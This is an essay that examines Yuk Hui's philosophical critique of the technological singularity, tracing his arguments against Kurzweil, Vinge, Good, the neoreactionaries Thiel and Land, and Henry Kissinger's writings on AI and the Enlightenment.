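# Yuk Hui's critique of the technological singularity

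## The singularity, Yuk Hui and the terms of the dispute

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. Both those who welcome it and those who dread it often talk as though the whole history of technology had been leading to it. Yuk Hui, a philosopher who first trained as a computer engineer, has argued against this idea for about a decade.

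Hui argues, roughly, that European powers have spread one kind of technology and one measure of progress across the planet since the Enlightenment, so every society now seems to be ahead of or behind others on a single path of development. In this account, the singularity is the end of that path. Like the Last Judgement in Christian history, it is the final event toward which everything moves and which gives the rest its meaning. Hui thinks this picture presents a regional history as the destiny of the species and makes other kinds of technology hard to imagine. He wants technology to develop in several directions, out of several ways of knowing and living, but does not ask anyone to give up computers or AI.

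Someone who expects AI to improve very quickly can reply that none of this bears on whether it will, since a forecast with religious origins can still come true. The force of the critique therefore depends largely on how much of the singularity is a story about history and how much is an argument about machines, which varies between versions of the singularity.

### Three ideas under one name

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) divided views of the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

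Accelerating change is the idea most people associate with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological advances speed up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In its strong form, the growth follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which a careful forecaster can use to estimate when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, meant something different by the term, a horizon past which prediction fails. Once there are minds greater than ours, he wrote, we reach "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." Yudkowsky's chess example illustrates the reasoning. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue, and by the same logic nobody can predict what a superhuman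 mind will do without being as clever. Vinge knew that the mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word in a conversation about ever faster progress. But he thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Vinge declined to forecast life after the singularity, though he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

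The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than humans can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good also guessed that such a machine would more likely than not appear in the twentieth century. That guess was wrong, but the argument does not depend on it, because it concerns what would follow if such a machine were built. Researchers still study the idea in this conditional form. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, distinguishes feedback through better software, better chips and faster chip production, each of which could be strong or weak.

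Yudkowsky noticed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends the historical growth of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099 contradicts Vinge, who held that nobody can see past that arrival. They also contradict the strong version of the intelligence explosion, since machines that design machines would make computing power grow faster than the historical trend. Yudkowsky complained about writers who blend the schools into "Singularity paste", and complained more about a fourth meaning, which he called apocalyptism, the second-hand impression that some nerds have invented a religion.

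In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, Hui (2019) describes world history as moving toward "an apocalyptic end", and names the technological singularity, the intelligence explosion and the emergence of superintelligence (an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field) as versions of it. He groups these ideas because each can serve as the end of a story about progress, which is his subject, so it would be unfair to classify this as apocalyptism.

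Grouping Kurzweil, Vinge and Good together, however, obscures how differently Hui's critique applies to each. An objection to treating history as a curve applies directly to Kurzweil. It applies less directly to Vinge, who hardly describes a destination when he says that what follows the singularity is unknowable. But Vinge also wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", which is the sort of inevitability Hui objects to. The objection may not apply to Good's argument at all, because that argument is a conditional about machines and doesn't depend on a belief in progress.

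### From Hong Kong to Heidegger

Hui comes from Hong Kong and studied computer engineering at the University of Hong Kong before moving to philosophy. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Goldsmiths in London under Bernard Stiegler, according to the Berggruen Institute's short profile, *Yuk Hui*. He taught in Germany for years and is now a professor at Erasmus University Rotterdam. His books include *On the Existence of Digital Objects* (2016), *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016) and *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019).

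Hui described his intellectual debts in *Técnica, individuación y mediación* (2025), a conversation with the Mexican philosopher Arturo Romero Contreras. He had planned to write his thesis on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger because he was convinced by Hubert Dreyfus's case against artificial intelligence, which drew on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. Meeting Stiegler changed how Hui read Heidegger. Stiegler had argued that tools and records help make human experience possible, rather than only serving it afterwards. From Gilbert Simondon, another French philosopher, Hui took the demand that philosophers study technical objects themselves and how they evolve, instead of grouping them under "culture". His engineering background matters too. When he says in the 2019 essay that he does not consider modern science and technology evil, he adds that they were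 the first things he studied.

Heidegger contributes the idea of *Gestell*, usually translated into English as "enframing". It refers to a way of seeing in which everything that exists shows up as stock to be counted, stored and used. A river, for example, shows up as energy for a power station. Hui (2020), in *For a Planetary Thinking*, finds the same thing in food delivery, where the courier has become one more resource in the system's calculations. Couriers risk traffic accidents because the platform uses its data to penalise late orders, and a broken bicycle can cause them more misery than an injured body. Heidegger thought this way of seeing, rather than any machine, was the essence of modern technology. He thought it differed from *technē*, the craft of the ancient Greeks, which he understood as bringing something forth.

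Hui accepts most of this but asks why there should be only two kinds of technics, and why the techniques of China or Japan should fit either one. He pointed out to Romero Contreras that Heidegger already recognised two kinds with different essences within the European tradition. Hui reports that he found it very hard to construct a Chinese or Japanese equivalent of Prometheus, the Titan who steals fire for humankind and stands at the start of the Greek account of technology. If the founding myths differ, perhaps people also understood their use of tools differently.

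### The antinomy and the butcher

Hui (2017), in *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, turned the question into what Kant called an antinomy, a pair of opposed statements that each seem to have good arguments behind them. The thesis is that technology is an anthropological universal. All humans move memory outside their heads, for example by drawing and writing, and free their bodies for other work by handing tasks to tools. Hui takes this account from the French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan. The antithesis is that technology is not universal in this way, because each people's cosmology, their picture of the world and their place in it, both enables and limits the technology they develop. On this view there are many technologies, and they differ in more than usefulness.

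As stated, the thesis and the antithesis contradict each other. Hui reconciled them in 2019 by writing that technology's universal dimension is only one of its dimensions, which makes the two claims true of different things. I suspect most anthropologists could accept that. It is harder to settle how much cosmology determines. On a weak reading, culture affects which tools people bother to build and what they use them for, which few would deny. On a stronger reading, different cosmologies lead to different lines of technology that need not ever converge. Hui's critique of the singularity needs something close to the strong reading, because technologies could differ from place to place and still lead to a single destination.

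Hui calls what varies cosmotechnics, which he provisionally defines as "the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities". Every culture has ideas about how the world is ordered and how to live, and its people join the two when they make things. Hui coined the term partly in answer to anthropologists such as Philippe Descola and Eduardo Viveiros de Castro, who hold that peoples differ in what they take nature to be, not merely in their opinions about a single shared nature. He admires their work but thinks they discuss technology too little. Western machines have already transformed the places these anthropologists study, and Hui doubts that anyone can simply restore an older nature there. He therefore prefers the concept of cosmotechnics to that of cosmology.

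Hui works through the example of Pao Ding, a butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic traditionally ascribed to a thinker of the fourth century BC. Pao Ding tells a duke that he saw the whole bullock when he began, and its parts three years later. Now he no longer looks with his eyes, but follows the animal's natural structure and slides the blade into the gaps between bone and tendon. He says that a bad butcher needs a new knife every month because he hacks through bone, while a good one cuts through tendon and needs a new knife every year. Pao Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years, and it still looks newly sharpened. After hearing this, the duke replies that he now knows how to live.

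Hui reads the story through two Chinese terms, *Qi*, a tool or utensil, and *Dao*, the way or order of things. (This *Qi* is a different word from the familiar one for energy.) Pao Ding is a master because he uses his knife in accordance with the Dao, not because he has a better knife or more skill. The duke is therefore right to take his description of butchery as advice about living. The story is a small example of cosmotechnics, since a technical act brings together the order of the world and the good life.

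The story of Pao Ding is a lovely example, but it does not fully support the argument. It describes a different relation to a tool and a different idea of what it means to perfect one's technique, though the tool itself is an ordinary knife. Nothing in the story suggests that a Daoist tradition left to itself would have developed machines unlike ours. Hui is aware of this gap and warns that the story is only an example from antiquity, that the relation between *Qi* and *Dao* changed repeatedly over Chinese history, and that what he has said does not amount to a program.

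### One technology, one timeline

Monotechnology, the opposite of many cosmotechnics, is one historical line of technology that people treat as the only possible one. Hui's wording varies a little. *One Hundred Years of Crisis* (Hui, 2020), an essay from the first months of the pandemic, refers to "mono-technology", a "mono-technological culture" and "mono-technologism", a faith that he thinks replaced monotheism in Europe. The phrase "universal mono-technology" comes from *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, an interview in Noema the same year with the magazine's editor, Nathan Gardels. There Hui says that modernization absorbed the differences between Chinese and Western cosmotechnics into this one technology, and he opposes "a quintessentially Western singularity."

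Gardels pressed Hui on what a Chinese alternative would look like, given that its visible products so far seemed to be gene-edited babies and the surveillance state. Hui answered that a better social credit algorithm or better 5G would only add to today's mono-technological culture. He wants what he calls technodiversity, in which technologies differ in their values, the kinds of knowledge behind them and the forms of life they support. Two countries selling the same kind of device under different brands would not qualify. This demanding standard excludes most of what is usually considered national difference in technology, and Hui did not offer Gardels a working system that meets it.

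Monotechnology brings a way of telling time with it. Hui calls this the global time-axis, a single timeline, set by European modernity, on which all societies rank as ahead or behind. China came onto it by force. Western powers had the technical means to defeat it in the nineteenth century, and after the Opium Wars Chinese thinkers argued over how to fit the new machines to the old order of *Qi* and *Dao*. Hui thinks they failed, because they understood technology too narrowly and were too eager to find Chinese equivalents for Western ideas. From then on the question for a modernizing country was how fast it could catch up. Catching up implies that there is something ahead to reach, and in the 2017 essay Hui says that a view of progress toward the singularity now holds the whole timeline in place. (His e-flux essay *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (2023) connects such end-times thinking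 with the philosopher Karl Löwith, who held that modern ideas of progress are Christian belief in worldly form.)

Hui concedes that the timeline is hard to leave. He wrote in 2020 that countries competing with the same technology cannot easily drop out, for fear that others will overtake them. Vinge had said nearly the same thing in 1993. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it merely ensures someone else gets there first. The two disagree about where this pressure to compete comes from. Vinge attributed it to natural human competitiveness together with what technology makes possible. If he is right, a world of many cosmotechnics would face the same pressure. Hui attributes it to a particular history, and thinks people could in principle compete over something else or in some other direction.

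## Peter Thiel, Nick Land and the singularity as a rescue of the West

*On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* (Hui, 2017) treats the singularity as a political hope. Hui wrote the essay in the early months of Donald Trump's presidency about neoreaction, an anti-democratic current of thought that developed on blogs around 2010. Its main writers are Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who wrote as Mencius Moldbug, and the British philosopher Nick Land. Hui adds the investor Peter Thiel, whom he compares to a king with Yarvin and Land as his knights. Thiel co-founded PayPal and Palantir, backed Yarvin's software company and served on Trump's transition team.

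Hui thinks Thiel and Land sense that the West is losing the lead it has held for several centuries, and that they look to technology, and ultimately to the singularity, to recover it without relying on politics. But the two men want rather different things, and Hui's diagnosis only partly fits each of them.

### Thiel's escape from politics

In *The Straussian Moment*, a paper for a 2004 conference on the French theorist René Girard, Thiel asks what the attacks of 11 September 2001 did to Western political thought. His answer starts in 1648, at the end of Europe's wars of religion. Europeans had killed one another over what human beings are and how they should live, so they made these questions private, and John Locke and the American founders put commerce in their place. Thiel calls this a strategic retreat and argues that it left the West with a theory that people mainly want prosperity,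 which cannot explain Osama bin Laden, who was already rich. He asks whether there is a way "to fortify the modern West without destroying it altogether".

Thiel considers several thinkers. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who became a Nazi, held that politics is about distinguishing friends from enemies, and Thiel imagines him calling for a new crusade. Thiel replies that a West which fought like that would become indistinguishable from its enemy. The political philosopher Leo Strauss suggests a quieter approach, in which a few people know the dangerous truths and protect the regime discreetly. Thiel's example is the secret cooperation of intelligence services. In Girard's darker theory, people copy one another's desires, fight over the same things, and make peace by killing a scapegoat. Once everyone knows the scapegoat was innocent, the method stops working and nothing limits the violence.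 Thiel ends by advising a Christian statesman to side with peace in every close case.

Thiel's essay mentions neither AI nor the singularity. The closest it comes is a passage on Schmitt, who feared a unified world that seemed to run itself, with clever planning in place of Providence. Following a medieval tradition, Schmitt expected the Antichrist to bring this world about by promising peace and security. Thiel comments, apparently in his own voice, that giving oneself up to such an artificial world is not worth it, because "the decisions that are avoided are always too important". This makes it harder to present him as hoping that machines will abolish politics.

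Five years later he was closer to that position. In *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Thiel wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He thought voters did not want free markets, and that the growth of welfare and the extension of the vote to women had made the problem worse. (He later added that he did not want to take the vote from anyone.) He therefore argued that libertarians should look for a way out of politics altogether, and suggested the internet, outer space and floating settlements at sea. He was fairly sober about all three, writing that an escape online might be more imaginary than real and that he did not expect a libertarian future in space before the second half of the century. He also warned against the idea that technology has "a momentum or will of its own" and will make people free without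 their effort. He thought politics and technology were in a race so close that one person's work might decide it.

Thiel does discuss AI in *Zero to One*, his 2014 book on startups. Hui quotes his comparison of strong AI, meaning machines at least as capable as people, to "a cosmic lottery ticket" that brings either utopia or extinction. But Thiel also says in the book that new technology has never been "an automatic feature of history". The book ends with four possible futures, and the best is an accelerating one that some people call the singularity. According to Shortform, a company that summarizes books, Thiel thinks people should pursue this future but that it will not arrive on its own. He also writes that companies that create new technology often resemble feudal monarchies, because a founder can decide alone and plan decades ahead.

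### Land's runaway machine

Land had been writing about the singularity since the 1990s. His 1994 text *Meltdown*, which reads like philosophy rewritten as cyberpunk fiction, describes the Earth as "captured by a technocapital singularity". A writer for Epoch Magazine explains the idea as economic and technical systems amplifying each other until capitalism behaves like an inhuman circuit that nobody directs. In Land's account, markets come to manufacture intelligence while governments try and fail to regain control, and human beings become "drag".

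Land even gives a schedule, in which history passes through thresholds in 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011, followed by an ellipsis. Each interval is half the one before it, from 256 years down to one, so the series can never get past 2012. This is nearly a singularity in the mathematical sense, with infinitely many thresholds in a finite time. Land offers no evidence for the dates, and most of them seem to follow from his choice of a halving series.

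This way of thinking became known as accelerationism. In *Meltdown* Land quotes the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or go further with it and "accelerate the process". Land chose to go further. Writers on the left later tried to use acceleration for their own aims, but Hui considers Land's version the most sophisticated and thinks the left-wing one is based on a shallow understanding of technology.

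Land's *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) is the best-known statement of neoreaction. Land argues that democracy rewards short-term thinking. A politician who holds office for a few years has every reason to spend what he can before his rivals take over, and voters reward whoever promises them most, so a democracy sacrifices its future to present spending. Land takes his remedy from Yarvin, who proposed that a state should be a company that owns a country, with shareholders who choose its managers. Residents would be customers, who could not vote but could leave. Yarvin thought Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai came close to this, as Prussia had under Frederick the Great.

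Both men blame the Cathedral, Yarvin's name for the universities, media and officials who, in their view, enforce belief in equality. Yarvin regards that belief as Christianity without God, handed down from English Puritans. According to d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, Land complained that the Cathedral was obstructing "acceleration into techno-commercial Singularity". Much of *The Dark Enlightenment* is about race, and it is ugly reading. In the last part, however, Land loses interest in racial nationalism and looks ahead to a "bionic horizon", past which genetic engineering makes a population indistinguishable from its technology. That prospect makes the racial quarrels seem trivial to him.

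### Hui's diagnosis

The "unhappy consciousness" in Hui's title is Hegel's term for a mind that has discovered a contradiction in itself and cannot resolve it. In Hegel's examples, which are religious, a believer feels that everything essential lies in God and nothing in himself, and he longs for a union with God that he can feel but cannot grasp in thought. For Hegel, this is a stage that consciousness leaves behind when it understands how the two sides of the contradiction belong together.

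Hui thinks the neoreactionaries are similarly stuck over the Enlightenment, which they treat as both remedy and poison. They want the commerce and invention it released but reject the equality that came with it. The contradiction is clearest in Yarvin, who calls himself a Jacobite, a supporter of the divine right of kings, yet admires Frederick the Great, who rejected divine right in favour of a social contract and sheltered Voltaire. Hui adds that Enlightenment thinkers never agreed about democracy. Diderot and Paine attacked monarchy, while Hume and Burke defended an aristocratic order, so the neoreactionaries are still repeating one side of the Enlightenment argument they believe they have left.

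Hui uses globalization to explain why the contradiction hurts now, and his explanation depends on a distinction between universalism and universalization. Universalism would be a set of values that humanity shares, and he says there has been none so far. Instead there has been universalization, in which powers with stronger technology exported their knowledge and values to weaker ones. Leroi-Gourhan had described a people's technical milieu as a membrane between them and outsiders, and Hui thinks the Opium Wars made China's membrane almost impossible to maintain.

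Then the direction of globalization began to reverse. China modernized, above all under Deng Xiaoping, whom Hui calls the world's greatest accelerationist, and countries outside the West started to catch up in industry and arms. Westerners had enjoyed globalization while it meant practising yoga in India and climbing the Great Wall, but not once Shanghai became as expensive as New York and Trump could accuse China of stealing jobs. Hui concludes that neoreaction expresses the anxiety of people who find that the West can no longer have both globalization and its privileges.

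His best evidence is a passage in *Meltdown*, where Land predicted that a "sino-pacific boom" would strip rich countries of their advantage, and that Europeans and Americans would respond with trade barriers, decaying welfare states and "the release of cultural toxins". This 1994 forecast has held up much better than the schedule.

If democratic politics holds the West back, a solution has to come from outside politics. Hui finds two versions of this idea. One is sinofuturism, the belief that China absorbs new technology without resistance while political correctness slows the West down. He regards it as a fantasy that outsiders project onto Shanghai, Hong Kong and Singapore. The other is the hope that a superintelligence would save human beings from politics. Hui sees a precedent in interwar German reactionaries such as Oswald Spengler, who combined hostility to the Enlightenment with enthusiasm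 for machines.

Land attacked universal values as the creed of one Protestant sect, and Hui agrees at least that universalism is "a Western intellectual product". But Land replaces those values with an intelligent machine that dissolves every cultural difference, which Hui calls another universalism. Hui proposes the opposite, "to fragment the world according to difference".

Hui is closer to his opponents here than he might like, because Aleksandr Dugin, a Russian theorist who sets national tradition against the modern world, also attacks Western universalism in the name of difference. Hui calls Dugin a true reactionary and says that he himself is not a traditionalist. He says people would have to transform their traditions before they could use them to take up technology differently. This separates him from Dugin, though he says little in the essay about what a transformed tradition would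 look like.

### Two men, two different hopes

Hui describes a single state of mind, but he takes its motive mostly from Thiel and its picture of technology mostly from Land.

Land was not really trying to rescue the West. Late in *The Dark Enlightenment*, just before the pages on the bionic horizon, he sets out three prospects for the modern world. The first, which he considers the most plausible and most encouraging, is a "Modernity 2.0" with a new centre, probably China. The second is a new dark age. The third is a Western renaissance, which he thinks most realistic as a sub-theme of the first. Hui partly acknowledges this, noting that Land never asks how the West might keep its supremacy and merely uses the neoreactionaries to advance his own "bionic agenda". Hui reads Land correctly on destiny. Land wrote in *Meltdown* that "Artificial Intelligence is destined to emerge", and nothing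 in that text suggests anyone could prevent it.

Thiel is the reverse case. He did ask, in almost those words, how to save the West, but he denied in 2009 and again in 2014 that technology follows a course of its own. Hui also attributes to him the view that only technology can help the West "recover from democracy". The image of recovery is Yarvin's; Thiel wrote of escape in his own essay. Hui's charge holds only insofar as Thiel wanted technology to do the work of politics, which one can want without thinking the result inevitable.

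Thiel's later interest in the end times complicates matters further. In *Peter Thiel on "The Straussian Moment"* (2019), an interview for the Hoover Institution, he said that people today want machines to do the thinking because they do not trust rationality, a complaint Hui could also have made. In February 2024, Thiel discussed AI, existential risk and the *katechon*, the biblical term for whatever holds back the end of the world, on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler. Bullard reported in *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* that by the autumn of 2025 Thiel had been speaking publicly about doomsday for two years and was giving four off-the-record lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. Bullard traces the interest to an Austrian theologian who introduced Thiel to Schmitt's apocalyptic theories some thirty years ago.

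Hui deserves some credit for starting, in 2017, from a paper that Thiel had given at a conference called "Politics and Apocalypse", well before the lectures made the connection obvious. But Thiel's position in that paper is not the one Hui's critique would predict. Thiel treats the pacified world that administers itself as the Antichrist's work, and the *katechon* matters to him because the end should be delayed, whereas someone who saw the singularity as salvation would want it to come sooner.

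### Possible, but not destined

Near the end of the essay, Hui concedes that opposing this politics does not mean we should "completely reject the possibility of a superintelligence". He argues that we should instead resist "surrendering to a destiny predefined by technological development".

Hui separates two claims that Land conflates. The first is that people could build a machine far more intelligent than themselves. The second is that, because technology is heading there, nobody has anything left to decide. The second doesn't follow from the first, even if the first is very likely. Hui worries about depoliticization and about what he calls proletarianization, a term he shares with Stiegler, who used it to mean that people lose their knowledge and skills to machines.

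Hui also sees an opportunity in what Stiegler called a "digital epoché", a period in which new technology suspends old institutions, so that people can rebuild them differently. His example is Finland, which was considering replacing some teaching by subject with more collaborative work. The example is modest, but it shows the sort of decision he thinks talk of destiny conceals.

The concession weakens Hui's argument more than he seems to notice, because nothing in the essay bears on whether machines can reach such a level, or how quickly. A reader could accept everything he says about Hegel, the Opium Wars and Trump and still have no reason to change their forecast of when machines will reach it.

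### Researchers with other politics

Most people who argue that AI will improve rapidly are neither investors like Thiel nor philosophers like Land, and their reasons need not involve the decline of the West. Good's argument about machines designing better machines, for instance, would be just as strong if someone with different politics had made it.

Hui mentions such people only once, in a footnote that wrongly lists Yudkowsky among the main thinkers of neoreaction and refers readers to a forthcoming book by Philip Sandifer. In an excerpt from that book, *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, Sandifer introduces Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land as "my three main characters", which is a much weaker claim. Yudkowsky is known above all for warning that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and that argument does not depend on neoreactionary politics. The mistake matters because treating a technical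 argument as part of a political movement makes it easy to avoid answering it.

Thiel and Land do have connections to the AI industry, mostly through funding and an interest in Land's writing. Thiel was an early funder of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, a forum post introducing a 2024 podcast. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called Land his "favorite philosopher", and *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* cites people in Silicon Valley who said more reading groups there were taking up his work. Land's ideas are worth studying because they have reached some of the people who fund AI, but this tells us little about what researchers believe. Yudkowsky's institute, for example, took Thiel's money and went on to argue that nobody should build superintelligence.

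Hui could better reply that his argument does not depend on anyone's motives. A researcher might vote for a generous welfare state and have never heard of Yarvin, yet be convinced that superintelligence will arrive within ten years whatever anybody does. She does not want to escape from democracy, but her view implies that citizens no longer have a say in whether to build such a machine, or what kind, and can only prepare for it. Hui would call that surrender, whatever her intentions. His account of universalization does not depend on motives either. British gunboats forced China to modernize regardless of what their crews thought about history, and a few companies could likewise spread one way of building and using AI without holding any theory of the West.

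This reply applies to many people who do not fit a portrait of Thiel and Land. It does not apply to those who think superintelligence is likely unless governments act and who want them to do so, since these people have surrendered nothing. It also does not show that the researcher in the example is wrong. Whether anyone could still stop or redirect the work depends on what states and companies are able and willing to do, and Hui wrote in the same essay that the competition to realize the singularity had already become "a major battlefield".

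## Kissinger's essay on AI and the Enlightenment, and Hui's reply

Hui next criticized Henry Kissinger, who had served Presidents Nixon and Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state. Kissinger did not share Land's enthusiasm for runaway machines. In his essay *How the Enlightenment Ends*, published in The Atlantic in June 2018, he feared that AI would end the period in which people relied on their own reason to understand the world, though he admitted he had no technical competence in the field. Hui replied in a lecture in New York that October and in an essay in January 2019.

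Kissinger's essay interested Hui because it presents AI as a turning point in human history, though it does not mention the singularity or superintelligence.

### Printing, Go and the Age of Reason

Kissinger came to the subject by accident. He was about to skip a conference session on AI when the speaker began to describe a program that would soon challenge the champions of Go, a board game more complex than chess. What struck him was that nobody had written the program's strategy in advance. It improved by playing against itself and learning from its mistakes. This was AlphaGo, which went on to beat the world's best players. (AlphaGo had also studied records of human games. AlphaZero, a later program that Kissinger discusses too, started from the rules alone, and in a few hours reached a level at chess that he says took human beings 1,500 years.)

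Kissinger argued that, until now, the printing press had changed modern history more than any other invention. It let the search for empirical knowledge displace religious doctrine, and an Age of Reason slowly replaced an Age of Religion. The ideas of that age shaped the present world order. Kissinger thought the internet had already begun to undo this. In his view, its users look up what they need at the moment and seldom ask about context, and politicians under pressure from many small groups have no time to reflect. He expected AI to go further because it could take over human judgement.

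Kissinger distinguished AI from ordinary automation by saying that automation deals with means and AI with ends, since "it establishes its own objectives". This is the least convincing claim in the essay. AlphaZero's designers gave it the objective of winning, and Kissinger later writes that AI will probably win any game "assigned to it". More accurately, people choose the end and the machine chooses the steps, including intermediate goals that nobody listed, and this narrower claim is enough to support most of his worries.

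### Kissinger's three concerns

Kissinger feared, first, that AI would produce results nobody intended. He thought a machine was more likely to misread its instructions, because it lacks context, than to turn on its makers. His example was Tay, a chatbot built to make friendly conversation in the style of a nineteen-year-old girl, which soon made racist and sexist remarks. He knew that some people in the industry blamed a badly designed experiment, but he thought Tay still showed how hard it is to give a machine a rule against offensive language when people disagree about what is offensive. He also asked whether small departures from what people wanted could add up to a catastrophe. Researchers now study such questions as part of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value.

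His next concern applies even when a system does exactly what its makers want. Go players used to play partly to win and partly to learn ways of thinking they could use elsewhere in life, but the program plays only to win. Kissinger argued that it changed the nature of the game by winning with moves no human had conceived. He wondered whether people could learn those moves, and professional players have since learned a good deal from Go programs. But copying a move because the program rates it highly is close to what Kissinger feared, that people would accept the result of a calculation as if someone had thought it through.

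Kissinger worried most about systems that reach the right answer but cannot explain it. He wrote that civilizations have always had some way to explain the world: religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the nineteenth century and ideology in the twentieth. He asked what would become of people whose society ran on decisions they could not interpret in terms meaningful to them. The list fits poorly with his title, "How the Enlightenment Ends", because it shows reason giving way to history and then to ideology before AI.

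Kissinger concluded that the Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas that a new technology then spread, whereas the present age has reversed that order by producing a powerful technology "in search of a guiding philosophy". He wanted AI developers to ask themselves the questions he had raised, and he suggested that the US government appoint a commission of eminent thinkers.

### The two later books

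Kissinger returned to the subject in *The Age of AI* (2021), written with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2021), reviewing the book for Project Syndicate, found the 2018 warning still central to it. He reported that Kissinger and his co-authors say AI will challenge the primacy human reason has had since the Enlightenment. Another reviewer, in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, regretted that the book lacked the earlier essay's alarm, particularly its prediction that AI would make mistakes faster and on a larger scale than people do.

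*Genesis*, written with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, came out in November 2024, a year after Kissinger died at 100. According to the Kirkus review, the book credits him with having "closely mentored" his two collaborators. *Genesis* is more precise about how the Enlightenment might end. In a passage quoted in the Publishers Weekly review, it expresses the fear that people who cannot follow an AI's reasoning might return to "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority". On this view, the Enlightenment would end with people once again believing things because a higher power had pronounced them.

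The authors also discussed alignment explicitly. The Washington Times (2024) reported that they would prefer that no general AI surpassing human intellect emerge unless it is properly aligned. They thought building a moral code into machines would be harder than any of the technical work, because they did not regard good and evil as self-evident. They also doubted that people could count on keeping control during a long "coevolution" with machines. *Book review*, a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, describes *Genesis* as frustrating to read but mostly right that AI is a big deal, and welcomes the authority it lends to worries about AI.

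Hui wrote his reply before either book existed, yet parts of it fit *Genesis* (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024) better than the essay he was answering. *Genesis* has parts called "In the Beginning" and "The Tree of Life", and the publisher's description (Hachette Australia, *Genesis*) describes AI as testing our relationship with the divine and perhaps starting a new phase in human evolution. In 2018 Kissinger wrote as a worried historian and used much less of this language.

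### Has the Enlightenment ended?

The announcement of Hui's lecture, e-flux's *What Begins After the End of Enlightenment?* (2018), put Kissinger among the *Gegenaufklärer*, the opponents of the Enlightenment. In the essay, Hui instead asked whether Kissinger had joined a line that runs from Giambattista Vico and Johann Gottfried von Herder through Edmund Burke to Land. Hui does not press the charge, which would be odd to bring against someone who mourns the Enlightenment. His main answer is that Kissinger is factually wrong, because the Enlightenment is still going on.

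Kissinger treats technology as a carrier of ideas. The printing press spread the ideas of philosophers, but AI has arrived without any ideas to spread. Hui thinks modern technology is itself a form of knowledge and rationality, so people who adopt it also adopt a way of understanding the world. He compares this with Marshall McLuhan's slogan that the medium is the message. A government that builds a railway, for example, needs standard measures, timetables, trained engineers and a habit of treating land and labour as quantities, whether or not its ministers have read any Enlightenment philosophy. On this view, AI extends the Enlightenment through technology rather than through philosophers' writings.

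Hui also objects that Kissinger ignores how the Enlightenment, a political movement as well as an intellectual one, spread through the same navigational and military technology that Europeans used to colonize the world. Kissinger's account of printing has another weakness, which Hui does not mention. Printers in China and Korea used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but no Age of Reason of the kind Kissinger describes followed, so the press cannot have been enough by itself. This supports Hui's general view that a tool's effects depend on the world around it, but not his stronger idea that different cultures would go on to develop different lines of technology.

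Much of the disagreement comes from the word "enlightenment", which Kant defined in 1784 as the courage to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. A doctor who prescribes a drug because a program recommends it, but cannot say why the program is right, has given up a little of her enlightenment in Kant's sense. This is Kissinger's point. She is also taking part in the advance of enlightenment as Hui defines it, because calculation has reached another part of life. Both descriptions can be true, and Hui nearly grants this when he writes that modern technology "has ended or accomplished the Enlightenment" and now goes its own way, which creates a need for a new philosophy, almost the same claim Kissinger had made.

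### Spengler's complaint

Hui sees the influence of Oswald Spengler, who described cultures in *The Decline of the West* as organisms that grow, age and die, behind Kissinger's thinking. He quotes Spengler's later book *Man and Technics* (1931), in which Spengler complained that the "white" peoples had thrown away their advantage by teaching their technology to everyone else.

Spengler called this "treason to technics". In his account, Europe and North America had owed their power to a monopoly of industry. They had the coal and, above all, the trained engineers, while the rest of the world supplied raw materials and bought the finished goods. Then manufacturers seeking higher profits moved production closer to their customers and exported their methods and managers too. Within thirty years the Japanese were first-rate technicians, as their victory over Russia in the war of 1904–5 showed.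 Spengler expected low-paid workers in Asia, Africa and South America to ruin the white worker next. His language is openly racist, and his economics resembles American arguments about jobs and China.

Hui sees a dilemma of globalization in the passage. Technology put every society on Europe's timeline, but it no longer belongs to Europe alone, so other societies can overtake Europe. Hui had already used this reversal to explain neoreaction, and he now interprets Kissinger's end of the Enlightenment as the decline of the West.

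Hui leaves out another claim in the same pages of *Man and Technics* that bears on his own position. Spengler held that only "Faustian" people, meaning Westerners, felt machine technology as an inner need. He thought everyone else had adopted it as a weapon and would discard it once the fight was over, so the West's railways and skyscrapers would be forgotten like the palaces of Babylon when its civilization died.

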